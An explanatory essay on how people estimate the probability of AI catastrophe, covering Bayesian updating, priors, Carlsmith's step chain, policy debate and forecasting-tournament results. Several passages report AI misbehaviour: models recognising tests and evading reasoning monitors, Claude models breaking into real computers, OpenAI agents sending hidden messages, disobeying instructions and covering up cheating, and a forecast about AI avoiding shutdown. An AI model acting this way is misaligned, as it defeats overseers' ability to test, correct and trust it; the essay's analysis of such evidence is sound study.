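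In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved, roughly, that two people who agree about which events are impossible can expect their forecasts to converge as they see more of the same evidence. Someone who starts with a probability of exactly zero never moves, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero. For everyone else, the speed depends on how strong the evidence is. Closing a 208-fold gap takes eight separate findings with a factor of 2, but 56 with a factor of 1.1, and repeated reports of the same finding count only once.

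People also have to agree roughly on the Bayes factors. When an AI company discovers and fixes dangerous behaviour in one of its systems, a sceptic may see people solving problems as they arise and apply a factor of 1/2, while a worried person may see evidence that the systems are dangerous and apply a factor of 2. After five such episodes, the sceptic's estimate has fallen from 0.12% to 0.004% and the worried person's has risen from 20% to 89%, so they are further apart in odds as well as in percentages.

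Some of the best evidence about AI is hard for outsiders to examine. In autumn 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The public can therefore update on METR's conclusion, but not on most of the evidence behind it. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

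In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from automated research were low for the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Sceptics can accurately cite the first finding, and people worried about the risk can accurately cite the second.

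### What safety tests can show

Developers could in principle supply a steady stream of evidence by testing whether their models behave well. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses such tests in arguing that severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals that a model pursues in most situations without its makers knowing, is "very unlikely". It cites four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experience with training designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and direct tests of their behaviour. Anthropic says each line shows that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they are largely independent, but much less so if a model that hid its goals would make several of them misleading at once.

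The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February. METR also reviewed this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

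Even Hubinger calls the risk from current models low. Worried people and sceptics both expected models at this level of ability to be unable to cause a catastrophe, so the absence of one has a Bayes factor close to 1 and should barely shift anyone's prior between the two views. Evidence that the models had good goals would distinguish between the views better, because more capable successors might keep those goals but won't share the current models' lack of ability.

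Behavioural tests are supposed to provide that evidence, but a model might recognise that it is being tested. Suppose a safe model passes a test 99% of the time, while a dangerous one passes 30% of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and every time if it does.

| How often a dangerous model recognises a test | Its chance of passing | Bayes factor for safety from one pass | From ten separate passes |
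|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 30% | 3.3 | About 150,000 |
| Half the time | 65% | 1.5 | 67 |
| 90% of the time | 93% | 1.06 | 1.9 |
| Always | 100% | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The evidence in the first row is strong enough to settle almost any argument about the model, but the evidence in the third row wouldn't settle any. In the last row, a perfect score is very slight evidence of danger, because a safe model sometimes slips and a dangerous model that knows it is being tested never does. Even these figures overstate the evidence from the tests, because they assume the model recognises each test independently. A model that has learned what tests look like will probably recognise all ten, and then the tenth pass adds almost nothing to the first.

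The numbers are invented, but models do often show signs of suspecting that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Anthropic says one limitation of its assessment is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. According to Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI's own documentation says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more of it than GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, which Zvi argues is a sign that alignment is getting worse, because the tests should become more misleading as models improve.

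A well-behaved model would also notice that a scenario looked artificial, probably about as often as a badly behaved one, so a model's suspicion is not itself a sign of bad intentions. But suspicion makes good behaviour less informative, which leaves each person closer to their prior. Even without suspicion, a test result can depend on details such as whether questions are multiple-choice and how the developers arrange the answers, as Anthropic acknowledged in a post quoted by Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

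Bad behaviour should be more informative. In the third row of the table, a dangerous model fails 7% of tests and a safe one fails 1%, so a single failure gives a Bayes factor of 7 in favour of danger. But incidents in 2026 show how hard it is to agree on what counts as a failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' computers without permission during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet.

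If the models believed they were attacking practice targets, they would have attacked whether their goals were good or bad, so the four cases barely distinguish between the hypotheses. Anthropic took this position in a letter to Congress, calling the incidents a consequence of the error "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". According to Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the company later retreated from the letter. Outsiders can still reasonably worry that a model's good intentions towards real people offer less protection than they seem to if it can act on real computers while believing they are imaginary.

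After finding the cases, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from other tests and from training, and found nothing else as serious. This is useful evidence about how often models break into real systems, but weaker evidence about their goals, because in the first stage Anthropic searched for signs of internet access, not bad intent.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay from November 2026, gives a similar explanation for the behaviour of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents sent one another hidden messages, disobeyed instructions and covered up their cheating. The essay attributes this to training that had rewarded undetected cheating, and to impossible tasks set in a poorly secured environment with the usual safeguards off. It says there is "no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment"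 in models on sale with reasonable safeguards.

The explanation is probably right about how the behaviour arose, but it doesn't reassure people on the other side. They have long feared that training would reward unnoticed cheating and that systems would then cheat in new situations. If both camps would have predicted the incident from the same causes, it can't change either camp's view much. It may still change the minds of people who had thought such behaviour impossible.

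### Where priors come from

Because the evidence is scarce, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, so how people choose their prior matters. Some take a base rate from past cases, which again requires choosing a reference class. Many adopt the views of people they trust. Others try to start from complete ignorance by giving every possible outcome the same probability, a rule known as the principle of indifference.

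Giving every outcome equal probability works for dice because the six faces are physically alike. Elsewhere, the answer depends on how someone divides up the outcomes, even if the evidence stays the same. If the possibilities are that AI kills everyone or that it doesn't, extinction gets 50%. If they are that AI kills everyone, that people survive but permanently lose control, or that people stay in control, extinction gets 33% and existential catastrophe, which covers the first two, gets 67%. Splitting the good outcome into nine while leaving the two bad ones undivided lowers existential catastrophe to 2 in 11, or 18%.

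Scott Alexander makes the same point in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* by imagining that astronomers spot a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The aliens might want to study us, convert us to their religion, buy uranium for their reactor or colonise Venus. These stories are neither equally likely nor equally specific, so counting them is a poor way to estimate the danger. Someone who listed 99 of them, added "the aliens kill all humans" and weighted them all equally would put the danger at 1%, and could halve that estimate by adding another hundred.

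The same problem arises with quantities. Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. Spreading belief evenly over the length gives a 50% chance that the next cube has a side under 1 centimetre. Spreading it evenly over the volume, which can be up to 8 cubic centimetres, gives the same event a 12.5% chance. Similarly, a person who claims to know nothing about when superhuman AI will arrive could spread belief evenly over calendar years or over the amount of computing power it will need, and the two choices would give different dates.

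Alexander himself recommends a version of the rule, at least for cases of total ignorance. If someone asks whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", and both words are meaningless to us, he says we should answer 50%. But we can't give that answer to every such question. We know just as little about whether bloxors are both greeblic and "trundly". If that also gets 50%, the probability that bloxors are greeblic but not trundly must be zero, although we know nothing that rules it out. To apply the rule, we therefore need a reason to treat one question as more basic than another, and we can't have one if we are totally ignorant.

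All of these methods still require judgement about AI itself. The most transparent way to make that judgement is to break the danger into steps and give each a probability, so that others can see where they disagree.

### A chain of steps to disaster

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known attempt. He considered one route to catastrophe by 2070, in which people lose control to AI systems that seek power in ways nobody intended. These systems can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as science or strategy, and they make plans and understand what power would let them do. He estimated a probability for each step on this route, assuming that the earlier steps had happened.

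| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to release | 40% |
| Some released systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
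| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%. The two steps at 40% lower the product most. On the third step, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many problems before release, and was unsure how often a system would successfully pretend to be better behaved than it is. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of disempowering everybody. But he also thought that a world that had already allowed that much damage would be in serious trouble.

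In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. That is a Bayes factor of at least 2.1, smaller than the uncertainty he had already admitted. His central estimate had varied between 1% and 10%, a factor of 11 in odds, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. Multiplying the lowest values he found plausible for each step gave about 1%, and multiplying the highest gave about 40%.

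In this chain, progress in AI can raise the estimate without any bad news about safety. Someone who agreed with all of Carlsmith's figures in 2021, but is now certain that companies can and will build such systems, would drop the first two steps and multiply the other four, which gives about 10%. (Carlsmith may have had other reasons for his own revision.) For someone who puts each of the later steps at 5%, the estimate would stay close to zero.

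Carlsmith warns about several ways in which multiplying can mislead:

- **Steps can depend on one another.** Two steps might each have a 50% chance, but if the second almost always follows the first, say 90% of the time, they happen together 45% of the time and not 25%. People who find it hard to imagine that the first step has really happened will set the second too low.
- **Adding steps lowers the total.** If someone is reluctant to go above 90% for anything, a chain of six steps can't come out above 53%, and a chain of 20 can't come out above 12%.
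- **There are other routes.** A catastrophe could happen even if one of the steps failed, so the product is a lower limit for the risk that AI seizes power. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for this.

He also had two doubts that pushed the other way. Detailed visions of the future usually turn out to be wrong, and his friends and colleagues worried about AI, which he expected to bias him in ways that are hard to correct.

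### A list of things that must go right

Pessimists sometimes reverse the argument and list what has to go well for people to survive. For example, developers must learn to give AI the goals they intend, every leading company must use the method, and governments must stop those that refuse. If there are six such requirements and each has an 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all is 0.8⁶, or 26%, which leaves a 74% chance of disaster. If disaster instead requires six steps with an 80% chance each, its probability is 26%. The answer depends on whether survival or disaster is assumed to require six things to happen.

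Carlsmith checked his own estimate by rewriting the argument as a list of ways to be safe, any one of which is enough. For instance, it might prove impossible to build the systems (35%), or, if they can be built, there might be no strong incentive to build them (20%). Working through all six items this way gives a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe, which matches his original 5% estimate of the risk. He admits that this was a weak test because he was already used to the first set of numbers.

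The dispute is therefore over whether safety needs many successes or only one, and the answer can differ from step to step. At Carlsmith's fourth step, some released system does enormous damage. If many developers can build such systems, the 35% chance of avoiding that damage covers many successes rather than one, because every developer has to avoid releasing a dangerous system. A disaster at the fifth step, by contrast, requires an AI system to defeat companies, armies and rival AI systems, so the pessimist's prediction depends on the AI succeeding many times, unless the defences share a weakness.

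A person who writes both lists will usually find that the answers don't add up to 100%. Writing both is useful because the mismatch shows which steps they have described too vaguely or wrongly counted as separate.

### Radical agnosticism and the safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks nobody should build such chains. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he argues that no one at the beginning of printing or fossil fuels had any real idea what they would bring, and that no one today can predict the longer-term effects of AI. He recommends "radical agnosticism", under which existential risk from AI is a "distant possibility", as is every other specific scenario.

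Cowen also argues that people talk themselves into pessimism because destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to foresee how a complicated society will hold together. The longer they argue about an unknown future, the more stories of destruction will impress them. This is a good reason to give little weight to the mere existence of a convincing story about doom. If clever people could produce one for 80% of harmless technologies and 95% of dangerous ones, its existence would have a Bayes factor of only about 1.2 in favor of danger.

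Alexander calls Cowen's conclusion the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He tries three ways of filling in the missing step. The first is that things that could kill humanity have a low base rate, so without strong evidence we should keep our estimate near zero. Alexander replies that inventions give a base rate of about 0%, but the arrival of more intelligent human species gives about 100%, since by his account each wiped out its predecessor. The 100% figure is much too confident, because there is little agreement about why even the Neanderthals disappeared. But he needs it only to show that people have to justify their choice of reference class.

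His second reconstruction is that doom is only one of a hundred possibilities, an argument the alien starship example was meant to refute. The third is that we should assume there is no danger until someone proves there is. Alexander compares this with early 2020, when doctors said there was no evidence that the new coronavirus spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, and the doctors treated the lack of a study as a sign of safety.

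Alexander is right about the logic. Each specific future may be unlikely, but many of them end in extinction. If there were 100 equally likely scenarios and 15 of them left nobody alive, each scenario would have a probability of 1%, but the probability of extinction would be 15%. Cowen also makes predictions about AI, even though he says no one can predict the effects of a radical technology. He expects the good from AI to outweigh the bad considerably, and he expects slowing down to leave Americans with a "more Chinese" version of the problem.

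But uncertainty doesn't establish danger either. Someone who argues that the risk must be at least 10% because nobody knows what will happen makes the same mistake as someone who infers safety from uncertainty. Alexander doesn't quite do this, since he says he has thought at length about his 33% estimate for extinction from AI and accepts that any number other than 50% requires a specific case. His criticism of Cowen's reasoning succeeds, but it doesn't support the 33% estimate.

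Cowen's most useful argument doesn't depend on agnosticism. He argues that people can't choose to keep the stable world they are used to, because history would disrupt it even without AI. The fair comparison is therefore between a future with AI and a future without it that has its own dangers. Suppose those other dangers carry a 3% risk of existential catastrophe this century, and AI would reduce it to 1% by helping with things like pandemics. Going ahead would then lower the total risk if AI itself added less than 2 percentage points, and raise it if AI added more. The sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 0.12% and the worried person who puts it at 20% would therefore make opposite choices. So Cowen's comparison requires an estimate of the risk from AI, which is the kind of estimate he wants people to stop making.

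### Doubt about the argument itself

Any estimate that comes from an argument is only as good as the argument. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg worked out the consequences in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which they wrote partly in response to fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. The probability of a disaster has two parts:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed).

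Suppose an argument implies that the risk is one in a million. We think there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a mistake, and if it does, we would put the risk at 5%.

- If the argument is sound: 0.000001 × 0.99 ≈ 0.000001.
- If it is flawed: 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005.
- Total: about 0.0005, or 0.05%.

The total is 500 times the argument's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. If the argument's figure were one in a billion instead, the total would still be 0.05%. If more people checked the reasoning and the chance of a mistake fell to 0.1%, the total would fall to about 0.005%.

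For the space shuttle, for example, NASA's managers claimed to be aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at about 1 in 100 (Price, 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). A manager who believed the official figure but allowed a 10% chance that the engineers were right should have put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. In January 1986, *Challenger* exploded after launch, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the evening before that the cold could make the rubber seals fail.

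Price asks whether people who dismiss the danger from AI have made a realistic estimate of the chance that they are wrong. If there is a 5% chance that the worried group is right to put the risk at 20%, that alone contributes 0.05 × 20%, or 1%, to the overall risk. A sceptic who puts the overall risk at 0.12% must therefore give the worried group's view a probability of no more than 0.12% ÷ 20%, or 0.6%. Some sceptics may be that sure, but that is a much stronger position than finding the arguments unconvincing.

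The same arithmetic applies to arguments that the risk is high. Someone might read a careful argument that AI has a 90% chance of causing a catastrophe. If they think the argument has a 60% chance of being flawed, and would estimate 1% if it were, they should put the probability at 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 1%, or about 37%. Long arguments about a technology that doesn't exist yet seem at least as likely to contain mistakes as calculations in well-tested physics. Allowing for error moves extreme estimates, high or low, towards what the person would have believed without the argument.

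That fallback is another prior, and the method doesn't provide a way to choose it. In the first example, a fallback of 0.01% instead of 5% would reduce the total from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 500,000. Physicists who discovered a mistake in the calculation about igniting the atmosphere would still have known that lightning and meteors had never ignited it, but people who found a similar mistake in their preferred argument about AI would have to go back to comparing inventions with species.

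### What such numbers can be used for

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that estimates so dependent on priors should not be used in public policy. They reposted *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* in October 2026 with a new preface, because p(doom) had become more influential but, in their view, no more rigorous. They think forecasting in general is valuable, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and they do not object to companies or academics using estimates of extinction risk.

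They argue that governments are different because governments use force and owe people reasons. If the two of them announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, any sensible official would ask how they knew. A core principle of liberal democracy is that the state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Banning companies from releasing models that anyone can download, for example, would burden some people because of a danger they may have good reason to doubt. Putting a number like 10% on a guess makes it look like the product of a tested method, so such a policy seems better justified than it is.

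A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and attend to present harms. Price replied that officials need only a credible risk, and that the greater the possible damage, the less credible the risk has to be, a rule he calls "big bang, low bar". He thinks the burden of proof falls on those who want to set the danger aside, since wrongly ignoring it would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Heather Douglas, that emergency rooms accept many false alarms because missing a heart attack is much worse.

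Some object that the probabilities are not objective. Price answers that this is normal, since the *Challenger* engineers had no large trials to draw on either, and doing nothing was also a choice. Another objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that a big enough imaginary disaster could then justify banning anything, however improbable the disaster was. Price accepts that this worry is reasonable in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, because many leading scientists in the field take the danger seriously and give it probabilities that are far from tiny.

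Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a rough upper limit for an acceptable risk to humanity. The typical sceptic's estimate of 0.12% is 12,000 times higher, so by this standard governments should take the danger seriously whichever camp's prior they accept. The standard doesn't settle which precautions they should take, though, because precautions have downsides too. Douglas's other example is the criminal court, which lets some guilty people go in order to avoid convicting the innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor in effect want governments to require strong evidence before restricting people, as courts do before convicting them, while Price wants governments to act on weaker evidence, as emergency rooms do.

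A simple rule shows when the choice between 0.12% and 20% affects a decision. A precaution is worth its cost if

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk it removes > cost of the precaution / harm of the catastrophe.

For a precaution that would remove a tenth of the risk:

| Cost, as a fraction of the catastrophe's harm | Probability needed to justify it | Sceptic at 0.12% | Worried person at 20% |
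|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | For | For |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Against | For |
| 3 in 100 | 30% | Against | Against |

Both estimates justify precautions that impose little burden and rule out ruinous ones. The choice of prior matters only for the cases in between, but those probably include some of the most controversial proposals, such as a long halt to training more capable models.

Narayanan and Kapoor also reply that nobody knows how much of the risk a precaution would remove, or whether it would remove any. They fear, for example, that limiting powerful models to a few companies would create single points of failure. Suppose a restriction has a 60% chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40% chance of raising it by a tenth. On average it removes only 2% of the risk, so every probability in the table's second column has to be five times as high, and the sceptic would now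 reject even the cheapest version. Price's low bar strongly supports investigating a danger and taking precautions that are unlikely to backfire, but it gives much weaker support to policies whose effects are as uncertain as the danger itself.

Governments can justify some precautions without settling the dispute, because those precautions also protect against more familiar disasters. The Breakthrough essay is contemptuous of p(doom), but it calls for governments to deal with AI-assisted attacks by criminals and hostile states, and points out that a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if it left survivors. A government could tighten controls on dangerous pathogens or improve the security of power grids for these reasons alone, and could defend the expense to voters who think the chance of an AI takeover is zero. These measures would also reduce the risk of extinction by some routes.

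## What studies of forecasters have found

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice brought together people with opposing views of AI for weeks or months of discussion. One aim was to see whether they would persuade one another, but they hardly did.

### The tournament of 2022

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. The experts included AI researchers, graduate students with a background in synthetic biology, and people who study existential risk at think tanks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in a team from their own group, and then joined people from the other group. They gave their final answers after reading another team's reasoning.

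The organisers offered money for persuading others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. They could also pay for accuracy on questions that would be resolved soon, but nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction. For distant events, they rewarded participants for predicting the other participants' forecasts. This gives people a reason to understand opposing views, but it doesn't penalise mistakes that everyone shares.

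*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The experts were more pessimistic in general, and especially about AI. Four months of discussion did not materially change either group's views.

Critics' explanations were that discussion had tailed off over the months, that few participants could make the best case for worrying about AI, and that the superforecasters had to think about many other questions at the same time. The institute designed a smaller study to test whether these things mattered.

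### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes this second study, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The journal *Risk Analysis* published a version in December 2025. They call the study an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents have to describe each other's position fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds.

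The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1%. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and generalists. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, had recommended many of them. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the typical worried participant. The two groups argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side. Most of the sceptics also questioned AI risk experts from Google DeepMind and elsewhere.

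| Probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Worried participants | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The study defined existential catastrophe strictly, as extinction or a collapse that would keep the world's population below a million, or its output below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Billions of people living permanently under the control of AI would not count. Either group might therefore give a much higher probability to losing control of AI than to catastrophe, and one worried participant did move some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover.

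Discussion explains little of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to how governments and the public were responding to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error. The sceptics' average fell slightly, although their median rose.

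The groups also disagreed when the researchers asked about AI killing more than 60% of people within five years. The medians were 1% and 32%, so the disagreement was not only about whether a few people would survive somewhere remote.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap either. In a final survey, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists mostly matched. Worried participants knew, for example, that sceptics distrusted theory without real cases and thought killing everyone would be very hard. But the sceptics left out one of the worried group's arguments, that survival requires many things to go right. People can also summarise an argument accurately without appreciating how strong it is.

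### How the researchers scored a crux

Participants spent much of their time looking for cruxes that would have an answer by 2030. They and the researchers came up with about 250 and made forecasts on a few dozen. For an event C, each person estimated how likely it was and how likely a catastrophe, U, would be if it happened. The researchers calculated the probability of catastrophe if C did not happen, using the rule that

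P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

In one example, Alice puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and she would raise her estimate to 28% if it does. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to 15.7% if it does not.

A question is informative for Alice if she is unsure of the answer and the answer would change her estimate a lot. The score for this is the expected fall in her uncertainty. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is

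H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p),

which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Alice's uncertainty is H(20%) now. After 2030 it will be either H(28%) or H(15.7%), and the average of those two, weighted by their probabilities, is only 2.1% lower. An infallible oracle who told her whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of it. Her question therefore scores 2.1%, which was about as good as the highly ranked questions for the worried group. When the researchers took each person's own best question, the median score was about 5% for the worried participants and 10% for the sceptics.

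A separate score measured how much the answer to a question would reduce disagreement between two people. The reduction is greatest when they disagree about what will happen but agree on what the risk would be in each case. Suppose two people would both put the risk at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% if it didn't. One gives such growth a 1% chance and the other gives it 44%, so their present estimates of the risk are about 1% and 40%. In 2030 they would know whether the growth had happened, and their estimates would agree almost completely.

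The study found no question nearly as good as that. The table gives median answers for some of the events.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of event: sceptics; worried | Risk if it happens: sceptics; worried |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 1%; 25% | 1%; 25% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about AI risk | 5%; 30% | 1%; 28% |
| Respected alignment researchers change theirs | 3%; 20% | 0.1%; 6% |
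| War between major powers | 2%; 11.5% | 0.2%; 40% |
| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 20%; 10% | 0.12%; 20% |

The event in the first row was one of the best cruxes, but it would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The groups disagreed about whether evaluators such as METR would find these abilities, but the gap would stay above 20 points either way. The median sceptic's estimate would rise only to 1% if evaluators found them, and the median worried participant's would still be about 23% if they did not.

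Arithmetic limits how much sceptics can expect their estimates to rise. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of seeing evidence that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Worried participants faced no such limit in naming an event that would probably reassure them almost completely, but they didn't find one either.

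Both groups said they would learn a lot if people they trusted changed their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because such a change would suggest that there was important new information. That is a sensible reason to defer to others, but it also means that the estimates of 11 people who share friends and sources aren't independent.

Some popular topics turned out to be poor cruxes, including whether AI would speed up American economic growth and whether governments would require tests of new models. The question about mathematics was also a poor crux. AI has since solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, but judging by the two groups' 2023 answers, this should have done almost nothing to narrow their disagreement.

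### What the two groups agreed about

The sceptics and the worried group both expected AI to become highly capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, and the worried group gave 88%. Some sceptics said that machines would also need strong physical abilities to do severe damage.

The groups also came close to agreeing about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a median probability of 30% to at least one very bad outcome from AI, and the worried group gave 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10. The typical worried participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the typical sceptic expected this in 2450.

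Timing accounts for only part of the disagreement. If the sceptics' 30% came from a constant yearly risk over the thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their estimate of 0.12%. The rest of the difference must come from the milder outcomes included in the 30% and from the sceptics' belief that most of the danger lies after 2100.

Several sceptics also disliked being called sceptics. One said that a 1% risk would be high, and another thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity in the same way as to a 25% chance.

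### Why they did not converge

Rosenberg and colleagues trace the disagreement to two starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which would make rapid extinction unlikely. Worried participants started from the history of more capable species, whose arrival has often wiped out less capable ones. Choosing either starting point means choosing a reference class, and therefore a prior.

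The two groups seem to disagree about what evidence means as well as having different priors. Different priors would explain why they remained far apart even when they imagined the same events, but if the groups differed only in their priors, the same evidence would multiply everyone's odds by the same factor. On the METR question, the median sceptic's estimate is about ten times higher if evaluators find the dangerous abilities than if they don't, while the median worried participant's is hardly any higher. These medians may come from different people, so the comparison is rough. Worried participants had apparently already allowed for such abilities in their estimates and were unsure about other things, such as whether researchers would learn to control AI.

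Rosenberg and colleagues also found that the worried group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's EA Forum summary, one reader suggested that this was a side effect of the subject, because sceptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, while anyone who expects a break with history has to explain why, which takes several steps. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, even when there is a good reason for making them. That reader added that if such an argument does not persuade people chosen for their accuracy, it is probably not good enough.

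The reply has some merit, but the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions about the next year or two, where complicated arguments seldom beat base rates. Nobody knows whether distrusting such arguments works as well for forecasts 80 years ahead. It would also help to know whether the worried participants trust long arguments on other subjects. If they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they already hold.

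Selection explains much of the size of the gap. The researchers chose people because they disagreed, and the final medians differ by a factor of more than 160, compared with a factor of eight for extinction in the tournament. Selection may also partly explain why participants were so hard to persuade. The sceptics had already spent months in the tournament, which rewarded persuasion, and still put extinction below 1%, so they were people whom the arguments had failed to convince. Recommendations from people who worry about AI presumably brought in committed believers on the other side.

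Scholars in other fields also often keep their beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents, and only about 34% of the answers reported that someone had changed their beliefs. Unlike the forecasters, those scholars could usually run an experiment together.

The study had 22 participants, too few to separate these explanations properly. The conditional forecasts best support the explanations based on differences in priors and in how people interpret evidence. Trust in long arguments plausibly has an effect, but the researchers did not measure that effect separately.

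### Whether accuracy on near-term questions should shift trust

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
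|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts' view of AI progress by a Bayes factor of between 2 and 4. The results are far from independent, because language models improved at everything at once, so the combined factor is probably much closer to that of a single result than to the figure of about 65 that four independent results would give.

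The experts and the superforecasters had nearly identical accuracy across all the resolved questions. The experts had expected too much progress in green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts may have expected faster change in every field, which would explain why they did better than the superforecasters on AI but worse on hydrogen.

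The institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. This is only weak evidence that accuracy is irrelevant, because the short-term questions were a poor test of who would foresee a sudden change. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that didn't happen.

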